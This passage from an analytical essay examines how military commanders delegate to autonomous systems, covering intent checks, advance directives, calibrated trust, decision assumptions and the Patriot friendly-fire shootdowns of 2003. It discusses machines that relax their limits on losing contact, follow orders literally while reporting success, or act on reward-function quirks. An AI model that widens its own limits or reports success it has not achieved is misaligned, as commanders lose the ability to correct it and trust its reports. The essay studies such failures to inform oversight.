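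*UAVGENT* (2026) adds a check during the mission. A language model stores a summary of the user's request, classed as holding a fixed position, tracking a target or searching an area. It then keeps comparing the drones' positions with that summary and corrects them if they depart from it. The check doesn't detect when an instruction has stopped serving its purpose, because the software judges the drones only against the instruction.

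Designers can also put a separate checker between the model and the machine to block any action that breaks a written rule. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends formal proof for the outer bounds of behaviour, because a mission goal in ordinary language is not specific enough to prove. An engineer may be able to prove that a vehicle's software will never order it out of a given corridor, but not that the vehicle will evacuate a casualty as the commander would wish.

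The same paper discusses "behavioural contracts", which guarantee that a system whose responses vary will keep a rule with at least a stated probability. Such a guarantee can look stronger than it is. If each of 40 vehicles keeps a rule on 99 per cent of missions, and their failures are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will break it when all 40 go out.

### Plays and advance directives

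A commander can avoid some of this translation by agreeing on a vocabulary beforehand. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) borrow from the sports team's playbook, in which one word from the captain sets off movements the players have practised. They argue that delegating to a machine requires a shared model of the task, arranged in levels. "Watch the river" might be at the top, with "fly there", "divide up the bank" and "report" below it, and individual manoeuvres below those. The supervisor can delegate at any level, giving a single broad order when busy and spelling out the details when they matter. They also describe a prototype of such an interface for planning drone missions.

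*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) explains that a person chooses a play, adjusts its settings and orders the robots to run it, but can still give one robot a different task if something unexpected happens. In IMPACT, a US Air Force system described in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, software plans how to carry out the play and selects the vehicles. The operator can change any part of a play while it is running, and the software then reallocates the vehicles.

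Plays suit delegation in which the machine chooses the method, while the people who design and call the play set its purpose. If enemy vehicles turn towards an unmarked ford, an operator with a working radio can alter the play within seconds, which is faster than writing a new order. Without a working radio, the operator can't alter the play, and the drones continue with one designed for a different situation.

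Devitt (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Meaningful Human Command*, starts with cases where nobody can intervene. Some systems act too fast for people to follow, as in cyber defence. Others, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, do so little for so long that their supervisors stop paying attention. One person may also have too many systems to watch at once. Devitt's solution is an "advance control directive", which people write before the mission to set what the system may do while it is out of contact.

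The document is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. For a machine, it would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover recovering a damaged vehicle and keeping records. Before signing, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow them. The group might have to decide, for example, whether an autonomous vessel on a covert mission should reveal its position to help a stranded ship.

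Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the medical outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This is a reasonable answer for a torpedo or a robot searching a collapsed mine, but the military version is harder in one way. Relatives and doctors can interpret a patient's directive in the light of what the patient cared about, whereas a machine out of contact has nobody beside it to do that.

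Devitt also accepts that orders for machines will differ from orders for people. A human subordinate gets room for interpretation, while a directive to a machine spells out many more options and approves particular responses to each. In this respect it resembles a more detailed version of the Befehlstaktik order to the platoon at the bridge. Hepworth and colleagues use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement, in which the machine receives authority under the commander's overall intent and works out the options and responses itself.

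### When the wording and the purpose come apart

Suppose the commander had told the evacuation vehicle only to take the casualty to the field hospital and stay out of sight. The vehicle could have followed that order exactly by parking under the trees until dark and then driving in, but the soldier might have died hours before it arrived.

So the commander adds a time limit of one hour. The vehicle takes a rough track at full speed, and the jolting reopens the wound. The commander then requires the soldier's pulse and blood pressure to stay within a safe range. Now the vehicle slows down whenever his pulse rises, until it can no longer arrive within the hour. It cannot meet both limits, so it does whatever its designers chose for that case. Each added limit deals with a mistake that someone foresaw. A human driver would not need these limits because he understands the purpose of the evacuation.

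A current language model would probably avoid the first of these mistakes as well, because it has learned from many accounts of wounded people, and these don't usually involve waiting until dark. Good testing should catch many of the other obvious errors. The remaining errors are more likely to depend on facts about the situation that the order leaves out. In *UAVGENT*, for instance, a search ends with the drones gathering in a tight formation around the target. That would be fine for a lost hiker, but if the target were a patrol hiding from the enemy, the drones would carry out the order and also reveal the patrol's position.

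A system's training can produce a similar gap even when the order is sound. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant unless told otherwise. It does so because of a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, which makes it favour familiar data when it chooses whom to follow. The soldiers, however, might conclude that it has grown fond of him. The habit is harmless on an ordinary march, but if the sergeant crawled forward to look at an enemy position, the vehicle might follow him. Soldiers who had been treating it like a loyal dog would be the least likely to expect trouble.

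People also follow orders to the letter. But a lieutenant who holds a useless bridge because he was ordered to usually knows it is useless and can say so over the radio. A machine in the same position may report that everything is going well, because it is meeting its stated goal.

### Should command replace control?

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues define it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They want to replace it with "meaningful human command", in which the machine acts on its own within the bounds of a commander's intent.

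They object to constant supervision mainly on practical grounds. It requires a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam or attack, and it slows the machine to the speed of its supervisor. They also see little sense in buying an autonomous system only to prevent it from acting autonomously. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command without constantly watching each subordinate.

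In the rest of the vignette, the vehicle raises more dust than expected on the way to the hospital, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and informs the commander. Then it comes to a fallen tree. The only detour that would keep it hidden adds 7 per cent. It reports this, as ordered, but the message doesn't get through. With the casualty stable and no contact with the commander, it takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

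A sensible driver would do the same, and Hepworth and colleagues present it as disciplined initiative. They say nobody programmed the vehicle for this specific event, but they also describe its decision as a failsafe that gives it more freedom when it loses contact. That means somebody decided beforehand that a lost link should relax the limits on the vehicle, when a designer could just as easily have made it stop and wait.

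Whether a limit should be loosened depends on what it was for. The 5 per cent rule was there to keep the commander informed, and the commander would hardly want the casualty to sit behind a tree because of it. The order not to blow the bridge without permission was meant to hold even if the radio failed. A lieutenant can usually tell these limits apart, but a machine needs the order to mark which ones it may relax. Otherwise it must infer this from the purpose, with nobody available to correct it.

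Supporters of control can point out that the vignette is an easy case, because a poor choice by the ambulance would mainly harm one casualty, whose commander had already accepted the risk. Hepworth and colleagues say their idea extends to all military systems that use AI, including weapons. Few people would be as comfortable with a weapon that widened its own target list by 7 per cent because it had lost contact. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt sets out, wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons and the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time.

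Hepworth and colleagues would answer that their commander still sets the limits, and that testing and certification justify the machine's freedom to act. Their best argument against requiring constant control is that an enemy can make it impossible, and an ambulance that halts whenever it loses contact may kill its passenger. A weapon, however, should often halt when it loses contact. The case for command in place of control is therefore much stronger for an evacuation vehicle than for an autonomous weapon system, and one vignette isn't enough to judge both.

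### Commanding agents as subordinates

Nichols (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, proposes that the US Department of Defense command AI agents rather than "use" them. An agent here is a language model with tools, memory and a way to plan its next steps. Nichols, who has led military cyber missions, would place agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions, and run them on models that the units control. Nichols wants units to control the models because an agent that depends on a company's distant servers is of little use to a unit that has lost its connection. A contract dispute or policy change could also switch the agent off before any fighting began.

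The proposal draws on Nichols's hobby of running dozens of agents at home, on graphics cards and small computers, with a standing mission to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. Nichols reports failing at giving the agents intent, refining the method and eventually learning it. Much of the literature lacks such first-hand experience, but this is one person's account, without figures for how often the agents got things wrong. Buying computer parts is also a forgiving task, because success is easy to measure and most mistakes cost only money.

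Nichols would have commanders judge agents by their results on individual tasks, much as the Army certifies soldiers, because an agent that succeeds at a hard task may still fail an easy one. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A captain who has seen a lieutenant bring a platoon back through enemy lines can reasonably assume that the lieutenant can read a map, but the same reasoning doesn't work for this model. So Bunker's "yes" on competence has to apply task by task, and a commander can say much less about a task that nobody has tested.

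Nichols cites a June 2026 national security memorandum to dispute the view that agents are only tools. The memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect requires discretion, the choice to follow a rule or break it, and that no tool has that choice. This argument relies heavily on the word "respect", and the officials may only have wanted the systems to obey the right people. If agents can choose to break rules, commanders have a reason to set tighter limits on them, whether or not they call them tools.

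### The case for calling it a tool

One objection to treating machines as subordinates is that a subordinate has to answer for what it does. A captain can ask a lieutenant why he left the bridge, and can discipline him if the reason was bad. Nobody can usefully reprimand a drone. Nichols concedes the point, and concludes that commanders must own all the authority and risk they hand to agents. Since a captain already answers for everything a lieutenant does, this may seem to change little. But the lieutenant answers for it as well, and knowing that he will have to explain himself is one of the things that makes him careful. With a machine, the commander has to get that care from design, testing and limits. (Who is legally responsible is a separate question.)

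The other objection is that a machine cannot understand a purpose. Bunker writes that machines do not grasp honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. An Air University summary of Dalrymple's thesis *Applying Ethics in an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2024) similarly reports that AI lacks human reasoning and can't comprehend subjective principles. Hepworth and colleagues agree that a machine won't understand as a person does, but they think a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent is enough. They may be right for many missions. For example, a vehicle can get a casualty to surgery without knowing what a life is worth.

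The dispute matters to commanders mainly because understanding makes behavior easier to predict. An officer who knows that a lieutenant understands the purpose of an order can guess fairly well what he will do at a ford that isn't on the map. If a machine has merely matched the right answers in every test so far, its commander has much less basis for predicting what it will do in a new situation. Better tests can narrow that difference, but they cover only the situations their designers thought to include.

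Michael suggests a way to avoid relying on the machine's understanding. He distinguishes "tethered" weapons, which work closely with a human operator, from those that operate far from any supervision. The operator of a tethered weapon understands the commander's intent and applies it in each exchange, so nobody has to program it into the machine. Michael thinks this matters most for guidance that is not "easily programmable", and he would rather have such an order acknowledged by a person than by a blinking green light. But the operator must stay close enough to intervene, so a tethered weapon loses some of the range and independence that make autonomous systems attractive.

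## What must a commander know about a system before trusting it?

When an operator stays close to a machine, the commander can rely on the operator's judgement. Once the machine is out of the operator's reach, the commander has to decide how far to trust the machine itself.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. A U.S. Army list of officers' papers summarises a military definition by Captain Nathanial Catt (2021), in which trust is a soldier's belief that the system will help to achieve the commander's intent in a risky situation.

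Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A captain may trust a drone but leave it in its case because launching it would take too long, or distrust it but launch it because there is nothing else to send. Soldiers' daily use of a machine is therefore weak evidence that they trust it, and even weaker evidence that they should.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do under current conditions. People who overtrust a machine expect more than it can do and tend to misuse it. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People who distrust a capable machine tend not to use it, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

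Trust can also be too coarse. If a drone's detection rate falls from 95 per cent to 50 and the captain's opinion of it slips only from "good" to "fairly good", the captain's trust has poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms. Trust can also lack specificity, meaning it doesn't distinguish one function from another. If a drone is excellent at finding its way but poor at telling a lorry from a tank, a captain who trusts the drone as a whole will trust its identifications too much.

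How far a commander should trust a system depends on the conditions and the job. A level of trust that was right at noon can be too high at dusk, even though the machine has not changed. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a highly lethal drone that an army fighting another army would find trustworthy and a peacekeeping force would not. A reliability figure also covers only the kind of success that the testers chose to measure. Wood points out that a system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking account of the civilians nearby.

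### Trusting a rifle and trusting a soldier

Soldiers trust their rifles because the rifles have worked before. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that trust based on observed reliability suits many kinds of equipment, but not a truly autonomous weapon, which won't be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. They think such a weapon calls for something closer to the trust between soldiers, which rests on understanding each other's values, beliefs and dispositions.

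The slides of a talk by the same pair, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, explain the reasoning more fully. Soldiers can predict from a thing's reliability what it will do in conditions they know, but for new conditions they need to know why it acts as it does. They need that knowledge of each other because a battlefield changes quickly and no training programme can include every situation. A rifle's behaviour has only a mechanical explanation, so they don't need the same knowledge of it.

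The kind of autonomous weapon Roff and Danks have in mind can recognise a change in its surroundings and make plans that go beyond its immediate task. It may do something new even in a familiar place, so its past behaviour is a poorer guide to what it will do next. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so soldiers can't work out its reasons by imagining themselves in its position. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for systems in the near future, more autonomy means less trust. They also argue that the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy these weapons prevents the deeper kind of trust from developing.

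They suggest three changes:

- A specialised handler could work with the system, as handlers already do with military animals.
- The whole unit could train with the system, in basic training or on missions where little is at stake.
- Armed forces could change how they develop and buy these systems, so that everyone understands them and what they are for.

Roff and Danks say the changes are compatible and that armies may need all of them. Each has a weakness that another partly offsets. A handler can learn a great deal about one system, but the unit loses that knowledge if the handler is killed or posted elsewhere. Training the whole unit gives more soldiers some knowledge of the system, but each learns less than a handler would. A better buying process is slow, but it lets soldiers object to an assumption while the designers can still change it easily.

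A British training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, attributes to Roff and Danks a different list, which consists of better training, transparent design and continuing evaluation. The card says that *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, contains guidance on all three. That publication requires, for instance, suitably qualified people and continuous assessment of the system. The complaint about current practice may therefore apply less to Britain now than it did in 2018, but a qualified operator may still not know how a particular drone behaves in smoke.

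A commander can talk about a weapon's "values" and "beliefs" without settling whether it has a mind. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that to trust a system in a surprising situation, one has to understand what it prioritises and which actions are open to it. He gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces, whose user doesn't know in advance what it will treat as hostile. The user can find that out by learning the robot's decision assumptions, meaning what it takes for granted when it turns inputs into actions. This fits with the view in RUSI's *Trust in AI* that people can trust an AI by holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to intention or morality.

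### The argument for familiarity

Familiarity is knowledge of a system's decision assumptions and behaviour, gained by study and use. Someone can spend a year near a drone without acquiring it. The argument that commanders need it goes like this:

1. A test record covers only the conditions tested.
2. War supplies other conditions.
3. What a system does in those conditions depends on its decision assumptions.
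4. A commander who gives a system freedom of action in those conditions must be able to foresee roughly what it will do.
5. So the commander must know its decision assumptions.

Suppose two drones have each watched a bridge on 300 test flights in clear weather without missing a vehicle. The first drone's software treats a blank picture as an empty bridge, while the second's treats it as a lost view. In smoke, the first reports that nothing is crossing, and the second reports that it can't see. A commander who had only their identical test records could not tell which drone would give a false reassurance.

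The figures show how much the record leaves open. If the flights were independent, 300 successes allow a tester to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the drone would fail on no more than about 1 per cent of flights in the same conditions. Now suppose one wartime flight in ten meets smoke. As far as the record shows, the drone might fail on every one of those, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises to

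0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

Another thousand flights in clear weather would hardly change this. Ten flights in smoke would be far more useful.

A test record gives a commander some evidence about how a system will perform in new conditions. A drone that works in rain and mist will probably work in drizzle. But someone has to judge whether the new conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the machine, and people are bad at guessing what those are. Danks mentions that pieces of tape on a stop sign can make the software in some self-driving vehicles classify it as a speed limit sign, even though it is still obviously a stop sign to a human driver.

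War is harder for a machine than bad weather because an enemy will look for the conditions it handles badly and then create them. A random sample of test conditions is therefore a poor guide to what the machine will face. Danks expects every system to have such weaknesses, and thinks designers can only hope to make them too troublesome to exploit. Bradford Tousley, then a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said his biggest worry was testing autonomous systems well enough to put a number on how far people trust them. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, quotes him as saying that commanders would otherwise never deploy them.

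The fourth step, that the commander must foresee what the system will do, is the easiest to dispute. A commander can instead restrict the system so that its mistakes do little harm. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armed forces may use these weapons, but doesn't justify rejecting them in general. If nobody knows how the drone behaves in smoke, the company commander could order the operator to bring it back whenever smoke appears.

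That works well for smoke, which anybody can see, but the operator still has to know that smoke matters and notice it. Leaving this to the drone is risky because, as Danks says, designers are good at making systems reliable in a particular context but not necessarily at making them recognise that the context has changed. A commander who gives a system less freedom can therefore get by with less familiarity, but still needs some knowledge of what would cause the machine to make mistakes in order to set sensible limits.

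### What a patrol drone takes for granted

This table gives invented answers for an unarmed drone whose task is to watch a river until noon and report enemy vehicles that cross. The designers of any such drone have to settle these questions, whether or not they realise it.

| Question | What the drone assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as hostile? | Any military vehicle that sends no friendly identification signal | A friendly vehicle has a broken transmitter, or the enemy comes in civilian lorries |
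| What does missing data mean? | If the camera shows no vehicle, there is no vehicle | Smoke covers the bridge |
| How sure must it be before it reports? | At least 80 per cent | A tank under a camouflage net never scores above 60 |
| How long does information last? | The map loaded at dawn stays correct all day | Enemy engineers finish a second bridge at ten |
| Where is it? | Where satellite navigation puts it | The enemy sends false signals, and every reported position is two kilometres out |
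| What should it do if it loses contact? | Wait ten minutes, then fly straight home | The enemy follows it to the company's headquarters |
| What should it give up first? | Coverage, to keep a reserve in the battery | In a strong wind, it leaves at 11.40 |

A commander can learn all of this without understanding how the camera software works, and most of the answers would fit on a card. Danks says developers should ask how to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't. A table like this would be one way to start.

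Which rows matter most to the commander depends on what the drone is for. For a drone used to give warning, the assumption about missing data matters most, because a false "nothing crossing" is worse than no report. If the drone's reports went straight to the artillery, the definition of "hostile" would matter more. A commander with only ten minutes with the operator should therefore start from the purpose of the order and ask which of the drone's assumptions could defeat it.

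More than one row can also apply at once. If the enemy jams the radio and sends false navigation signals at the same time, the drone waits ten minutes and then flies to a place two kilometres from home. Someone could know both rows and not foresee that. Montgomery describes the same difficulty with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, where officers can read each if-then rule and still be surprised by how the rules interact. One engineer she cites remarked that "complexity inhibits understanding" and noted that a ship might have as many as seventy-five of these rules.

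A list of a system's assumptions isn't enough to make people familiar with it. They also have to use the system to see how those assumptions operate together. An operator would probably learn more from an afternoon spent jamming a drone, blinding its sensors and feeding it a false position than from another week of successful patrols.

### What familiarity is worth

The delegation model shows why the same machine can deserve freedom from one commander and not from another. Deciding from headquarters still has an expected loss of σ². When the commander is unsure of the subordinate's overshoot b, as with the unfamiliar lieutenant, the expected loss from delegating is

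(mean of b)² + (variance of b).

Suppose a robot vehicle has to choose an observation post on the road, and the expected loss if the commander keeps control is σ² = 9. The commander has barely seen the vehicle work. The commander's best guess is that it overshoots by one kilometre, but the standard deviation of that estimate is four kilometres. The expected loss from delegating is 1² + 4² = 17, which is more than 9, so the commander should keep control.

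A month of study then reduces the standard deviation to one kilometre, with the same best guess. The expected loss is now 1² + 1² = 2, so the commander should delegate. The vehicle is no better than before, but the commander no longer has to allow for such a wide range of bad possibilities. These numbers are illustrative.

Familiarity may also reveal that b is large. If the month of study shows that the vehicle always overshoots by five kilometres, the loss from delegating would be 25, and the commander should keep control. (An engineer could correct an error that regular by subtracting five kilometres, but many errors are less regular.) Someone who judged a training course by how much it increased soldiers' trust in the vehicle would count this as a failure, although it prevented a bad decision.

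The model can also be used to calculate the value of studying the system before deciding. Suppose the commander's initial uncertainty about b follows a bell curve with a mean of one kilometre and a standard deviation of four, and study would reveal b exactly. There is about a 53 per cent chance that b is less than three kilometres in either direction, in which case the commander delegates. Otherwise the commander keeps control and loses 9, as before. Study therefore lowers the expected loss from 9 to about 5.7, even though it has nearly an even chance of leaving the commander's decision unchanged.

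The model's weak point is that it uses a single b for all conditions. The month of study might have taken place on dry roads. A commander who knows only that the vehicle overshot by about a kilometre each time should raise the standard deviation again when the first snow falls. A commander who also knows that the vehicle measures distance by counting wheel turns can predict that the wheels will slip, so the vehicle will overestimate how far it has gone and stop short. The record gives the commander a value for b, and the decision assumption gives a reason to expect that value to change.

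### People are opaque too

Wood defends opaque systems by arguing that people are fundamentally opaque too, and that trust has never depended on a clear view into someone else's mind. Commanders trust lieutenants without one, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

He is right about transparency, but the argument for familiarity depends on a rough ability to predict, and commanders have several ways to predict what people will do. The captain and the lieutenant have attended similar schools, and both know without discussion that smoke can hide a tank. The captain can also ask "what would you do if they went for the ford?" and learn something from the answer. Human abilities also tend to come in familiar combinations, unlike those of the AI model that Nichols described. Most of what a commander knows about a new lieutenant comes from knowing other people, and very little of that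 knowledge applies to a drone.

Armies know that people also misjudge trust. A captain gives less freedom to a lieutenant he has never met, for much the same reason as in the model. Treating a machine the same way would mean giving it no more freedom than a rather unusual stranger would get.

### Systems that their makers cannot explain

A harder objection is that there may be no list of assumptions for a commander to learn. A designer can look up the drone's 80 per cent reporting threshold in a file, but if the software learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures, nobody wrote down what makes a picture score above 80. The software might rely on tracks in the mud as much as on the tanks themselves, and its makers may be unable to tell whether it does.

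Catt's answer is explainable AI, meaning software that gives reasons for its conclusions. An operator can then ask why the system chose a target and compare the answer with what he knows. Wood is more doubtful, citing research suggesting that a system with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as one without. A bad explanation can also damage trust more than none, and a plausible one can make operators ignore a justified feeling that something is wrong. He thinks explanations may still help someone who already knows the system well.

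Without reliable explanations, people have to infer a system's assumptions from its behaviour. An operator can show the drone a tank on concrete, where it leaves no tracks, and see whether the score drops. Patient trials of this kind can reveal a lot, but like any tests, they cover only the conditions tested. An operator who tries the drone on concrete and snow and infers that it ignores tracks may still be wrong about how it behaves on sand.

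This weakens the conclusion of the argument for familiarity but doesn't defeat the argument. A commander can't expect to know a learned system's decision assumptions as one knows the range of a gun. Study provides well-supported guesses about them and some idea of which situations those guesses don't cover. That is still much better than a success rate alone, because someone has chosen the trials to expose wrong guesses. In situations the guesses don't cover, the commander has to rely on setting limits.

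### Handlers and dogs

Wood proposes that people act as handlers for such systems, as they do for military dogs. In his example, the handler of a combat assault dog can't see into its mind and knows it may disobey, but still takes it into danger. The handler has trained with the dog and can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood claims that this sort of trust comes far more from familiarity than from transparency. He says pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

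The comparison with pets also shows the danger of relying on familiarity. Owners' trust isn't evidence that they are right, and Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity may bring trust without the ability to predict. Owners can often tell that something is wrong with their dog, but they aren't always as good at predicting what it will do. Wood says that a handler also needs some technical knowledge, which is close to the argument above.

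Wood's practical advice is more useful than the analogy. Armies tend to buy a finished system and then train someone to operate it. Wood would bring in the future handler while engineers are still training the software, so that the handler sees the data it learns from, the mistakes it makes and how the engineers correct them. He would also have handlers try to trick and break the system, help technicians find out what went wrong after a mission, and have some say in any retraining. A handler involved this way would know, for example, that a drone learned from pictures taken in summer, and would be wary of relying on it in winter.

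With its mine-detector dogs, the US Army already has something like the arrangement Wood describes. As Nichols notes in War on the Rocks, the Army officially calls the dogs a specialised detection tool, yet it gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. It judges the readiness of the dog and handler as a team.

Wood notes that fear or excitement may lead a dog astray, whereas a machine may fail because of a programming error, bad training data or enemy interference. The handler therefore has to look for different warning signs, and a drone may give none. A dog's mistake is also more likely to be limited to that dog on that day, whereas the same software may run in hundreds of drones, so a mistake in one can mean a mistake in all of them. A handler who knows one drone thoroughly may therefore have learned something important about the whole fleet, but others can use it only if somebody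 collects what handlers find.

Soldiers' attachment to robots is another difficulty. Wood repeats a story of a bomb-disposal soldier who took a damaged robot to the repair shop in tears, asking whether they could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Armies buy such robots partly to spare soldiers these risks. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can move to another vehicle when the first is destroyed. That might help, although soldiers may still be attached to the vehicle itself.

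He calls his account a sketch and leaves the technical and institutional problems to later work. One of these problems is that a dog handler usually has one dog, while an operator may have forty drones. One person could perhaps know all forty if they ran the same software, but it is hard to see how if they came from six manufacturers.

A handler doesn't entirely remove the commander's problem either. In Wood's scheme, officers give orders to handlers, who judge in the field whether the system is safe and lawful to use and hold it back if it isn't. The commander then has to trust the handler, a more familiar task, but the handler's warning is of little use if the commander can't understand it. For example, a company commander needs to know before writing the order that the system can't see in smoke and won't alert anyone when this happens.

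### When the system changes

A software update can change how a drone behaves over a weekend, whereas a lieutenant whom the captain has known for a year will stay much the same. If the manufacturer's update makes the drone start treating a blank picture as a lost view, the operator's most useful knowledge about it is out of date. The operator may not know about the change, because the drone looks the same and handles the same in good weather.

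In the model, an update adds to the variance of b. After the month of study, the mean and standard deviation of the robot vehicle's overshoot were both one kilometre, for an expected loss of 2. Suppose an update then shifts its behaviour by an unknown amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three kilometres. The expected loss rises to 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, and the commander should take back control until someone has studied the new version. If the standard deviation of the shift is only two kilometres, the expected loss is 6, and the commander can leave the vehicle in control. To tell these cases apart, the commander needs some account of what the engineers changed.

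Behaviour can also change without a software update, and a new map or a new list of friendly vehicles may be enough. According to the U.S. Army list, Holloway and Pantaleon (2024) warn that algorithms may "drift" from the functions their engineers designed, and that this damages trust between levels of command. A two-year-old certificate would not reveal any of these changes.

Some of the remedies are routine. The manufacturer can state which decision assumptions an update affects. The handler can keep the trials that the old version failed and rerun them on the new one, which is much quicker than starting afresh. Nichols's proposal that units control their own models would also help. He argues that commanders who don't control a model's weights (the learned numbers that produce its behaviour) are less able to understand or trust it. A unit that holds its own copy can also decide when to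 change it.

Refusing updates isn't safe either. The old version may have a fault that the enemy has discovered, and the update may fix it. If the company has to fight tonight, its commander may have to choose between a drone with a fault that everyone knows how to work around and a corrected one that nobody in the company has flown.

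## Does familiarity lead to better-placed trust?

For decades, air defence crews have had to decide how far to trust their machines. Missiles arrive too quickly for a person to handle every step of a response, so warships and ground batteries use computers that can classify an approaching object and fire at it. These systems provide the longest record of people delegating lethal decisions to machines, and in several cases crews shot down aircraft they should have protected.

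### What Patriot took for granted

The US Army first fielded the Patriot missile system in January 1984. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that an engineer told him the automatic mode's logic was adapted from Safeguard, a system for fighting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space.

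Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and a friendly aircraft is easier to mistake for a threat. Hawley and his colleagues found its automatic rules too "brittle" for ordinary air threats because they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Early guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for a person to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't shoot any down. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war, kept using automatic mode, and then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds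 that the officers who controlled Patriot fire spent the next 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

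The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The criteria also included the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave the crew no warning. The battery could send the encrypted signal but hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.

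Patriot therefore classified anything with this flight path and no reply as an anti-radiation missile, but a friendly jet with a failed transponder doesn't reply either.

The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats rather than the missiles Iraq was known to have, and didn't focus on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment hadn't yet arrived from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider situation.

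The British board of inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Knowing this would have given the crew a reason to wait, but waiting would have been very risky if the target had been a real missile. It would have been safer to act weeks earlier, when somebody who knew how broad the criteria were could have narrowed them to fit Iraq's missiles, as the board thought they should have been.

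### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give people a second look before any engagement.

On 2 April, a Patriot system displayed a track for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley says investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot.

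US Central Command described the mistake differently. It found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In Hawley's account, they were instead shooting at a position where there was nothing, and the jet happened to be close enough for the missile to home in on it.

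If Hawley is right about the order, this is the clearest case for teaching people a system's decision assumptions. The director thought of "ready" as a state of preparation. One sentence on a card would have explained that Patriot in automatic mode needed only a ready launcher and a hostile track to fire.

But Hawley allows that the director may have known this and forgotten it as the missile seemed to approach. In that case, another lecture wouldn't have helped much. The director would have needed to practise giving that order to batteries in that mode, preferably in an exercise where the simulated missile hit a friendly aircraft.

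An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what they had learned from their training and commanders.

### How a reliable system can mislead its crew

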